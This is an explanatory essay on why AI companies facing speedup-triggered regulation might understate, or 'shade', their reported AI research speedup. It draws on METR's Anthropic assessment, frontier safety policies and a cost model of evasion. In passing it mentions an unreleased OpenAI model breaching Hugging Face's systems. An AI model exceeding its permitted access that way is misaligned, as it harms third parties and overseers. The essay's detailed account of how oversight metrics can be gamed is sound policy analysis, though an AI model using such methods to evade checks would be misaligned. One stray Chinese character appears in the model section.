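# Incentives to Understate AI Research Speedup Once a Reported Number Triggers Regulation

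## What a research speedup figure measures, and which rules depend on it

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, use those models to help research the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and increasingly suggest which experiments should get computing time. A research speedup figure is an estimate of how much faster this help makes the research. OpenAI and Anthropic have included such figures in their safety policies, and new duties begin when the figure reaches a stated value. Some researchers, company employees and executives now also want governments to control the pace of AI development.

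A company that would have to slow or halt its work once its research speedup figure reaches a certain value has a reason to keep the figure below that value. The same company may have a reason to advertise a high figure to investors, recruits or policymakers. How far it can shift the figure in either direction depends on what goes into it, and "speedup" can refer to several different ratios.

### The parts of the figure

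A *speedup multiple* is the pace of AI research or AI progress with AI assistance, divided by the *baseline*, a reference pace without that assistance. At a multiple of 2, progress that would take a year at the baseline pace takes six months. The *measurement window* is the period over which someone measures the current pace.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had deep access to Anthropic's internal evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's multiple at about 2 for October 2025 to October 2026, relative to the pace over the previous twelve months. The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR's staff also used other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, so outsiders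 can see only part of the basis for the estimate.

A *trigger* is a rule under which duties begin when a reported figure reaches a stated value, the *threshold*. A *determination* is the formal finding of whether the figure has met the threshold. Measuring the figure and making the determination are separate jobs, though under the company policies described below the same company does both.

People can agree on a measurement and still disagree about whether it meets a regulatory trigger. METR's central estimate of the speedup was about 2, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project used these numbers in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) to put the speedup due to AI alone at about 1.7. (That fits a multiplicative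 calculation, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra pace would give 1.8.) METR's central estimate would therefore meet a twofold trigger that covered all acceleration, but not one limited to the part that AI caused. Both readings are defensible. A company that picks one because of where the threshold lies is *shading* its figure, which means choosing among defensible methods, or wording a result, so that the reported number falls on the preferred side.

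### Three quantities that share a name

*Labour uplift* is how many times faster staff do their own work with AI. An engineer who uses AI to finish five days' work in one day has a labour uplift of 5 on that task.

*Algorithmic progress* is the discovery of better algorithms, architectures and training methods, which yield more capability from the same computing power. Anthropic has sometimes called these discoveries "compute multipliers". Their pace depends on labour and on the computing power researchers have for testing ideas.

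The *capability progress rate* is how fast a company's models improve per unit of time on a chosen scale. Better algorithms and larger training runs both raise it. The measured rate depends heavily on the scale. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, noted in a 2026 report that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested a new, steeper trend for its Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

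Because each quantity only partly determines the next, a large labour uplift can accompany a modest change in how fast models improve. The day after the Anthropic assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on it, published a rough conversion between the two in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra takes the finding that capability progress has doubled and infers the staff's uplift from it.

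The calculation begins with "effective compute", a measure of overall capability that multiplies training compute by the accumulated compute multipliers. When two factors multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose that algorithmic progress supplied a share *s* of the baseline growth and that larger training runs supplied the rest. If effective compute now grows twice as fast while training compute keeps to its old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference, and algorithmic progress must run faster by a factor of

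$$1 + \frac{1}{s}.$$

The factor is 2.5 when *s* is two thirds and 3 when *s* is one half. Cotra's estimate is roughly 2.5 to 3, so it fits a baseline in which algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of the growth. Cotra uses a wider range, 2 to 3, in the next step because both the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

That step converts an algorithmic speedup into the labour uplift needed to produce it. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to some power and multiplies the results to get output. Labour and experiment compute are assumed to matter about equally, so each gets a power of one half. If experiment compute stays on its old path, the labour uplift has to be the square of the algorithmic speedup. The low-end speedup of 2 therefore requires an uplift of 4, and the high-end speedup of 3 requires 9.

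This is the uplift that would double capability progress at first. Keeping progress doubled takes more uplift, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each further one takes more work. Hiring and growth in compute were enough to offset this at the old pace. When progress doubles, the easy ideas run out faster but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months of this, the uplift needed today is about 10. Cotra calls the number very uncertain and notes that it is close to what Anthropic's staff informally report about themselves.

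The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about experiment compute. If Anthropic also doubled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, the labour uplift needed at the outset would fall by half, to between 2 and 4.5. Karthik Tadepalli makes a related argument against METR's attribution, that a company whose researchers have become more productive has every reason to buy them more compute. In Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), software progress varies with labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45, and growth in research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. By the multiplicative calculation used above, the speedup due to AI itself would then be under about 1.4. But a company may have bought some of that compute because AI had made its researchers faster, so a rule on "speedup due to AI" would have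 to specify how much of the resulting progress to attribute to AI.

The gaps between these values matter more here than the exact values. The same formulas convert a labour uplift of 2 into an algorithmic speedup of about 1.4 and a capability speedup of only 1.2 or 1.3. A threshold of "twice the normal pace" would therefore be reached very early if it referred to labour, and much later if it referred to capability. On Cotra's estimates, a single company could today truthfully report 10, 2.5 to 3, or 2, so it could give the 10 to recruits and the 2 to a regulator.

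### Thresholds in company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) contains the most explicit speedup threshold. It sets two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' situation in 2024. This is close to a labour measure. Once a model reaches this level, OpenAI must have security controls of a matching standard.

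A model reaches the "Critical" level, defined as fully automated AI research, if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a speedup figure. The model must cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies a baseline of about twenty weeks.

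OpenAI's threshold is a rate of capability progress five times that of 2024. In Cotra's formulas, a fivefold capability speedup would require an algorithmic speedup of 7 to 9, and hence a labour uplift of roughly 50 to 80, even before diminishing returns. A simple square-root rule shouldn't be trusted that far out, but it does show how far a fivefold threshold is from a twofold one. The rate must also hold for several months, which adds delay. If "several" means six, a company running at exactly five times the 2024 pace would make thirty months of progress at the 2024 rate before the lagging indicator was met. OpenAI also has latitude over what counts as a generation, because the threshold gives the o1-to-o3 example instead of a scale.

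OpenAI takes the measurement itself, using evaluations that its own team develops or adopts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. If the threshold is reached, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. However, a separate clause on marginal risk lets the company, subject to conditions, adjust the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protections.

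The self-improvement threshold has not yet been tested in public, but the Critical level has. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The rewrite may well change the fivefold test. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first such designation in any category, and described the stronger safeguards the model needed for release. A company can therefore designate its own model Critical and still release it, so the "halt" looks more like a demand for safeguards than a stop. OpenAI also did not avoid the label in this case.

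Anthropic's threshold is much lower, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2025, includes a comparable level, at which the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers this framework alongside the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind itself assesses whether a model has reached that level. Reaching it leads to tighter security and a review of the company's safeguards. Because "substantially" is less precise than OpenAI's one fifth, DeepMind has more discretion in its assessment and outsiders have less to check.

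### The law, and proposals to change it

No law in force appears to tie a duty to a speedup figure. The evidence is indirect, but it comes from people who would have good reason to mention such a law. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* on 18 November 2026 that nobody knew what "pacing" AI development would mean in practice, and that the idea still needed bill text. The main proposals of that autumn also treat a legal limit on pace as something for legislators to create. The best-known statutes use other quantities. As enacted, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both identify the largest models by the computing power used to train them.

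A speedup figure can lead to legal liability by one indirect route. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and not make materially false statements about their compliance. If a company has put a speedup threshold in its framework, a false statement about whether it has met that threshold could become a legal matter, even though no legislator chose the threshold and the company can rewrite it.

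The only direct evidence so far comes from voluntary policies and one case of a company at a threshold it set for itself, Anthropic in 2026. Claims about how companies would behave under a statutory speedup trigger are therefore forecasts, based on theory and on experience with reported thresholds in other fields.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposed two thresholds for automated AI research, each with measurable indicators and policy recommendations. The subject became political in July 2026, when over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development.

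In response to that letter, IFP proposed a conditional form of pacing. Analysts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If an activity exceeded its threshold, policy would give the company incentives to move computing power and talent into either spreading existing AI capabilities through the economy or research that makes further automation safer. IFP mentions activities "above a certain speed" as one candidate for pacing, but leaves the number to later analysis. Companies would share information about trends in research automation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would write guidelines on rapid capability improvement and have a budget of at least $84 million a year. IFP leaves open whether the government should influence where the freed resources go. It also stresses that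 research paced this way might still improve models much faster than today, so the duty could be fairly light, and companies would then have less to gain from staying under the threshold.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further by outlining legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It rests on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would assess risks each time they began to train or internally deploy a new frontier model. Government agencies or licensed third parties would also test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could use a defined administrative process to block a release, training run or internal deployment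 that posed an unacceptable risk.

The speed limit is triggered by a jump in capability from one model to the next, not by a speedup multiple. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei, who suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Someone would still have to decide whether a given model is "significantly" more capable, and a company in a hurry to use that model would have an incentive to understate its capability rather than the pace of research.

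In modelling for the AI Futures Project, Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every incremental model from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, both with wide uncertainty. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic decides which models those are. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this commitment and dismisses it as hopelessly inadequate. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid automation, Lifland expects it would delay full AI research automation by about two weeks and white-collar automation by about four.

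Under Amodei's last principle, which is closer to an ordinary threshold rule, the government would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, a limit that doesn't require estimating what the research achieves.

Other designs also avoid the speedup figure. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to measure capabilities on a single scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private benchmarks to make gaming harder and third parties testing companies' internal models. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. An inspector would need the date training finished but no estimate of the pace of research. Companies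 would have much less room to distort what they report, although the rule would restrict a company just as much if its research had not sped up.

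## When a company gains by understating its speedup

A company that measures its own research speedup has to settle many small questions first, such as which models to include, which dates to compare and what scale to use. For a good number of them an expert would accept two or three answers. Shading exploits that freedom. A company shades a figure when three things are true:

1. At least two methods or wordings were defensible, in the sense that a competent outsider with no stake in the result might have chosen either.
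2. The company chose between them partly because of the side of the threshold on which the result would fall.
3. The people who chose knew that this was a reason.

The second condition can be checked by considering a different threshold. If the company, given the same evidence, would have reported one figure under a threshold of 2 and another under a threshold of 3, the threshold affected its choice.

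Honest error fails this test, because a company that mismeasures in good faith would have made the same mistake wherever the threshold was. (Its mistakes can still all run in one direction if the method has a built-in bias, so a run of low figures doesn't prove shading.)

Motivated reasoning is harder to separate from shading. Researchers who would hate to stop their work may check a high estimate three times and accept a low one after a glance, while believing they are being careful. The threshold affects their choice without their knowing it, so the third condition fails. The published number is just as low either way, and an outsider without access to internal messages usually can't tell which happened. The distinction matters mainly for remedies. Fines deter people who knowingly shade more than people who sincerely prefer the low estimate. Setting the estimation method in advance removes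 the choice for both groups.

A company can keep the evidence behind a figure secret without understating the figure, though secrecy makes understatement harder to catch. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

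Fraud requires a statement that the company knows to be false, such as invented data or a description of a method that nobody used. Everything in a shaded report can be true, so a law that punishes only false statements may not cover it. But shading can easily become fraud, as when a company picks the lowest of several analyses and then falsely claims that it had planned to use that one all along.

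### Four hypothetical cases

Suppose a company runs five sound analyses and publishes only the lowest, in order to stay under the threshold. This is the clearest form of shading, and it can lower the reported figure substantially. Say the true multiple is 2.2 and each analysis has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single analysis, chosen in advance, has about a 25% chance of coming out below 2, while the lowest of the five has a 77% chance. (Real analyses share data, so their errors would partly coincide and the effect would be smaller.) If the company published all five with the lowest as its headline, it would still be shading, but readers could correct for it. A company would be cautious rather than shading if it had always reported its lowest estimate, to investors as well as regulators, since before the rule existed.

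Another company might measure a speedup of 1.96 and announce that it is "below two". The statement is true, and if the rule compares the point estimate with 2.0, the company is also correct that it hasn't reached the threshold. But the wording may be shaded, because with an error of even 0.1 nobody can distinguish 1.96 from 2.04, and a writer with no threshold in mind would say "about two". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that its speedup was not yet a factor of 2, while one indicator in the private version of the same report implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether Anthropic shaded its wording depends on why it chose that wording,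 which can't be determined from the numbers.

A company might also delay its study by a quarter. Strictly speaking, it hasn't understated anything, because it has reported nothing. But at twice the baseline pace, the delay allows six months of ordinary progress before any duty begins. The company does understate its speedup if the rule relies on the most recent study and it cites last year's lower figure as its current one. Everything in that report could be true, even though the company chose the study's date because of the threshold. Legislators can address this case more easily than the others by setting the study date in the rule.

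The last company actually slows its research, and its multiple stays at 1.9. Its figure is accurate, so this isn't shading, and the slowdown may be what legislators hoped for. But the figure can mislead if the company slows only what the study measures. For instance, if it holds back its best model until the measurement window has closed, the figure will be accurate for the window but not representative of the year. Genuine slowing also produces *bunching*, an excess of reported values just on the favourable side of a threshold. Shading produces the same pattern, so bunching alone doesn't prove that a company shaded its figure.

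### Why a trigger would lead to shading

The argument that companies would shade their figures under a speedup trigger has four premises:

1. Crossing the threshold is costly to the company.
2. The company controls the figure.
3. Outsiders cannot check the figure cheaply.
4. The company has no equal gain from reporting a high figure.

If all four premises hold, a company whose true multiple is slightly above the threshold gains by reporting a value slightly below it. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

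Crossing the threshold may not be much of a burden. The duties in IFP's version of pacing could be fairly light, and OpenAI gave its own Astra model the "Critical" label without treating that as a bar to release. Some executives even say they want a slowdown, and Amodei has asked for one in law. But a company can want the whole industry to slow down without wanting to slow down alone while its rivals carry on, and an ordinary trigger applies only to the company that crosses it. (If one company's crossing slowed everybody, the calculation would change, and a company that had fallen behind might even have a reason to report a high number.) The burden could be very large if the duty is to halt. The introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) quotes a post according to which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that AI which can do AI research is by far the company's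 top priority, ahead of making models that sell. A company with that priority would give up a lot to avoid stopping.

The company also doesn't fully control the figure. Many people work on a speedup estimate, and some of them may have signed the July 2026 letter on pacing. An executive who wanted 1.9 from a team that had found 2.6 would need that team to stay quiet. Outsiders can also run benchmarks on released models without the company's help. These checks limit how far a company can move its figure, but they leave plenty of room for small changes, since nobody resigns over the choice between two reasonable start dates. Public benchmarks may not help much either, because Epoch AI's results and Anthropic's own disagreed about whether there had been any speedup.

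Checking a company's speedup takes little labour, but getting access is difficult. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people a little over eleven weeks, including some fifteen interviews with staff. That is roughly half a person-year, which costs very little compared with pausing a frontier AI company. But METR's staff were inside Anthropic because Anthropic had agreed to it, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that even then they did not have unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models. They also couldn't determine whether the speedup had reached a twofold trigger, since the values they thought possible ranged from well below 2 to well above it. Outsiders with good access can therefore estimate a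 company's speedup roughly at modest cost, but they can't tell which side of the trigger it is on when it is close.

That leaves the rewards for reporting a high figure. Their effect is easier to judge with a simple model of the company's choice.

### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are hypothetical, and only their relative sizes matter. A company knows its true multiple, and the threshold is 2.0. Reporting a value at or above the threshold reduces the company's payoff by *C*. Lowering the reported figure by *d* reduces the payoff by *kd*²/2, which represents analysts' effort, staff objections and the credibility lost by using a strained method. Because this loss grows with the square of *d*, it is very small for 小 distortions but large for big ones. A regulator detects the distortion with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*, so the expected penalty is *pF*.

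A company above the threshold gains by shading when

$$\frac{kd^2}{2} + pF < C,$$

which makes the largest worthwhile distortion

$$d^* = \sqrt{\frac{2(C - pF)}{k}}.$$

If *C* = 100, *k* = 1000, *p* = 0.1 and *F* = 500, the expected penalty is 50. The company would then spend up to another 50 on distortion, so *d*\* is about 0.32. Companies with true values between 2 and about 2.32 report just below 2. Companies above 2.32 report the truth, because hiding it would cost more than crossing the threshold. Doubling *p* raises the expected penalty to 100, which equals the cost of crossing, so companies stop understating their speedup.

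| Values used | Highest true value reported as below 2 |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 2.32 |
| No detection (*p* = 0) | 2.45 |
| *p* = 0.15 | 2.22 |
| *p* = 0.2 | No shading |
| Crossing costs twice as much (*C* = 200) | 2.55 |
| Distortion costs a quarter as much (*k* = 250) | 2.63 |
| Distortion costs four times as much (*k* = 4000) | 2.16 |

Raising the detection probability *p* from 0 to 0.1 lowers the limit by only 0.13, but raising it to 0.2 eliminates the remaining shading. A regulator who judged enforcement by its early results might therefore give up too soon. The penalty also has to rise with the cost of crossing the threshold. If crossing costs 200, companies still shade up to 2.45 when *p* is 0.2.

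The result for a doubled *p* assumes that a regulator catches small distortions as often as large ones, which is probably wrong. If the chance of detection instead grows in proportion to the distortion *d* and reaches 0.1 at *d* = 0.32, doubling that chance lowers the limit only to about 2.23. Companies just over the line still understate their speedup slightly, because a shift of 0.05 is very hard to notice.

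Understating the speedup also delays the duties for less time than the table might suggest. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A company that starts at 2.0 and speeds up by 0.1 each quarter would pass 2.32 in its fourth quarter, and from then on it would do better to report the truth. It would gain most of a year without the duties. That may be very valuable in a field this fast, but *C* should then be the cost of crossing the threshold early, which is less than the cost of crossing it at all.

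Wide measurement uncertainty has the same effect as a low *k*. If everyone could measure the multiple to within 0.05, a company could move its figure by 0.3 only by using a method that no competent analyst would defend. When reasonable methods disagree by a whole point, it can move the figure that far just by choosing one of them over another. The model can include this effect by letting the cost depend on the distortion divided by σ, the typical disagreement between methods. Then *k* is proportional to 1/σ², and the largest worthwhile distortion is proportional to σ. Doubling σ cuts *k* to a quarter and, with the starting values above, raises the limit from 2.32 to 2.63.

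On AECI, Anthropic's benchmark scale, METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 and the range across alternative analysis choices as 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval describes chance variation within one method, which a company can't choose, though it can cite the uncertainty in its defense. A company could use the range across analysis choices more directly, by choosing an analysis that gives a lower estimate. When METR included models from all developers, for example, the estimate fell to 1.4. A company that wanted to be under 2 could adopt that analysis and defend it in good conscience.

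Uncertainty also makes deliberate understatement harder to detect. If an investigator repeats the measurement and gets 2.3, that doesn't show that the company chose its figure of 1.95 deliberately, since two honest teams could easily differ by that much. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A regulator this unsure would also hesitate to set a large penalty, because it might punish a company for an honest error.

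### The rewards for a high figure

So far the model has left out any benefit from reporting a high speedup, and there are several. A high figure tells investors that a company's lead may grow, and it tells researchers who are choosing an employer where the fastest progress is. It helps in politics as well. In September 2026, as Brinsa recounts, Amodei urged AI companies to slow down because their systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their own successors. An executive who asks for a law on those grounds needs the speedup to look real. (A company that opposes such a law has the reverse interest, and can use its low figure with legislators and regulators alike.)

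If these rewards were large enough, companies would have no reason to understate. But the rewards grow gradually with reported speedup, while the trigger imposes its entire cost at the threshold. Few investors would value a company much less at 1.95 than at 2.05, so close to the threshold, the reward a company loses by understating is smaller than the cost it avoids. Suppose investors' enthusiasm is worth 100 to the company for every whole point of reported speedup, so that a company loses a further 100*d* when it lowers its figure by *d*. This assumption is generous, because a rise from 1 to 2 would bring in as much as crossing the threshold costs. Even so, with the other starting values unchanged, the limit falls only from 2.32 to 2.23.

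A reward for the crossing itself would have a stronger effect. If the prestige of being officially past 2 were worth 50, understatement would stop in this model. If it were worth more than 150, some companies with true values below 2 would begin to overstate their speedup. This is conceivable, since being the first company to reach a formal threshold for self-improving AI would make headlines, and some investors might take the determination as evidence of technical leadership. But the determination would probably be much less appealing if it came with an order to stop work.

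Companies can also avoid the trade-off by reporting a different measure to each audience. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* tells the public that delegating AI development to AI systems is speeding up the company's work. Anthropic has also advertised that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That figure can be accurate even if the rate of capability progress has only roughly doubled. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers several measures, including the use of AI agents inside the company, lines of code changed, research experiments and an in-house capabilities index. Publishing them together at least lets readers see that the company had more than one measure to choose from.

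This considerably weakens the objection to the fourth premise. Companies are rewarded for high figures, but those rewards discourage understatement only if investors and regulators look at the same number. A company that can advertise one measure to investors and report another to regulators has little to lose by understating the reported one.

Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), discusses METR's estimate and Anthropic's redactions alongside the company's plan to sell shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, and calls the "intelligence explosion" one of the promises of the AI boom. Other critics are more direct and accuse Anthropic's marketing staff of trying to raise the share price. That motive is plausible, but there is little sign that it affected METR's estimate. Salvaggio says Anthropic commissioned the assessment, but Bot Mutiny reports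 that METR took no payment for it, only free use of Anthropic's models. And in August, about three months before the planned share sale, Anthropic said its speedup was not yet a factor of 2, when a company that cared only about investors would have rounded up.

Salvaggio's technical complaint is stronger. Benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, and companies train their models directly on such tasks, so rapid gains on them may not carry over to the harder parts of research, such as choosing a hypothesis or recognising that an approach has failed. Salvaggio points to a 2026 experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents coped with the engineering but kept pursuing fruitless approaches. A company that wanted a high figure could therefore overstate its speedup by choosing a measure that relies heavily on benchmarks,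 and it could easily defend that choice.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind made one statement suggesting a low speedup and another suggesting a high one within about seven weeks. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and adds that some components of the work are becoming automated but humans remain involved. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Argon's model card marks DeepMind's thresholds for both the automation and the acceleration of AI research as "not reached". According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

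On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that he linked it to the lab's stronger position against its competitors. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

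Both statements can be true. Suppose a lab's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index. Improvements have since become harder to find, so the lab would now gain only 7 points a year without AI, but with AI it still gains 10. Progress has not accelerated, yet AI is responsible for three of every ten points, which most people would call a major factor. Naam, who doubts that there will be runaway self-improvement, argues that labs may need better AI just to maintain their pace. The speedup multiple here is 1 relative to the lab's past pace and about 1.4 relative to the pace it could manage today without AI.

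The faster release schedule isn't conclusive either, because the four Gemini models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release variants more often without improving its best model any faster. Three of the four came out after Argon, so Kavukcuoglu could also draw on evidence unavailable for the October report, although a few weeks is a short time for the overall evidence to change.

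The two accounts are hardest to reconcile on Argon itself. In October the company attributed Argon's strong score to computing power and organisation. In November Kavukcuoglu gave self-improvement much of the credit for a run of releases that began with Argon. The accounts are compatible, since several causes can operate at once, but their emphasis differs enough that a reader would think AI's contribution was modest from the October report alone and large from the interview alone.

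Each statement's emphasis suited its audience, since the low-sounding one appeared in a safety document that applies thresholds and the high-sounding one in a newspaper that investors read. This fits the idea that companies give different measures to different audiences, but it is weak evidence of shading, because an honest company describing two different quantities could have made the same two statements. DeepMind also seems to have had little to gain from understating. FutureSearch judged in October that DeepMind was well short of its thresholds and put the chance of a reported crossing before the end of 2027 at roughly 31%. In the cost model, a company that far below the line has no reason to lower its figure. To check whether the two statements agree, a regulator could ask DeepMind how much its capability index would have risen without AI's help.

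## Goodhart's law and the record of other reported thresholds

No law yet attaches duties to a speedup figure, so evidence on how organisations would treat one has to come from other reported figures. Bank regulators set capital requirements partly from the banks' own estimates of risk, and China's central government has graded city officials on pollution readings that their own cities reported. Economists have tested both kinds of figure for understatement. The record for AI companies is shorter and comes from a public chatbot ranking and legal thresholds on computing power.

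### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with some measure of the money supply. If it tries to control spending by controlling that measure, people move their money into forms that the measure leaves out, and the relationship no longer holds. *Goodhart's law* is now better known in the looser form that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

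The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point about government programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). According to *Campbell's law*, the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Under a speedup trigger, a company might understate its figure, and it might also reorganise its research so that AI's help shows up less.

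Neither law predicts how large the distortion will be.

### Four ways a speedup figure can go wrong

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can break the link between a goal and the measure used to track it. Here the goal is to know the real pace of AI research, and the measure is the reported speedup multiple.

*Regressional* effects come from noise. An estimate is the true value plus an error, so a regulator who sorts companies by their estimates also sorts them by their errors. Suppose true multiples average 2.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the measurement error has the same standard deviation, and both are normally distributed. A company that measures 1.9 then has an expected true multiple of 2.1, so it probably escapes a twofold trigger by luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this variant is the easiest to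 beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the noise. But the correction requires the average and spread of true multiples, which nobody knows for such a small group of companies.

*Extremal* effects appear when a measure leaves the range in which people have tested it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. A speedup figure built on benchmarks could fail in the same way. When a company's models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores can hardly rise, so the measured pace drops even if research is speeding up. Labour uplift has a different limit, because it loses meaning for projects that AI agents carry out alone.

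*Causal* effects come from the regulator's own intervention. For example, a regulator might measure progress by companies' released models and then order a 90-day wait before each release. In the first year of the rule, about three months of progress would fall outside a twelve-month measurement window, so a company with a true multiple of 2 would appear to have one of about 1.5, even though its researchers had not slowed down.

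*Adversarial* effects need another party with its own aims. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A company facing a speedup trigger might move the researchers whose work is most automated into a product division that the study doesn't cover. It could also exploit the other mechanisms on purpose, for instance by still using a benchmark that its models have outgrown.

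Only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a motive to mislead. An honest company can still report a figure that is much too low, and a rule that fixes the method in advance won't help if the method no longer detects progress.

### Changing the report and changing the conduct

A company that wants to stay below a threshold can change what it reports or change what it does. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013), a study of Chinese air pollution, makes this distinction. It counts false or hidden readings as manipulation, but not temporary driving bans, factory closures or orders to burn better fuel, because these reduce pollution, however inefficiently.

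When the European Banking Authority pressed European banks to hold more capital in 2011, many raised their reported capital by shrinking their "regulatory adjustments", the corrections that turn the equity in a bank's accounts (book equity) into the capital that counts under the rules. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, found no matching increase in book equity and no reduction in risk. The size of the effect varied substantially between countries, which suggests that some national authorities allowed their own banks to do this.

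A regulator may be happy if a company really slows down to stay under the threshold, since that may be what the rule was for and nobody has to enforce anything. The regulator should be less happy if the slowdown is brief. Ghanem and Zhang note that some local governments, desperate to meet an annual target, turned to emergency measures near the end of the year. A company could likewise pause its AI agents for the last few weeks of a measurement window and lose very little research.

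### Trading risk and later losses

Large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their trading portfolios, usually measured as *value-at-risk*. If a bank reports a one-day value-at-risk of $50 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators multiply the reported figure to set the capital the bank must hold against trading losses, so a lower figure saves the bank money.

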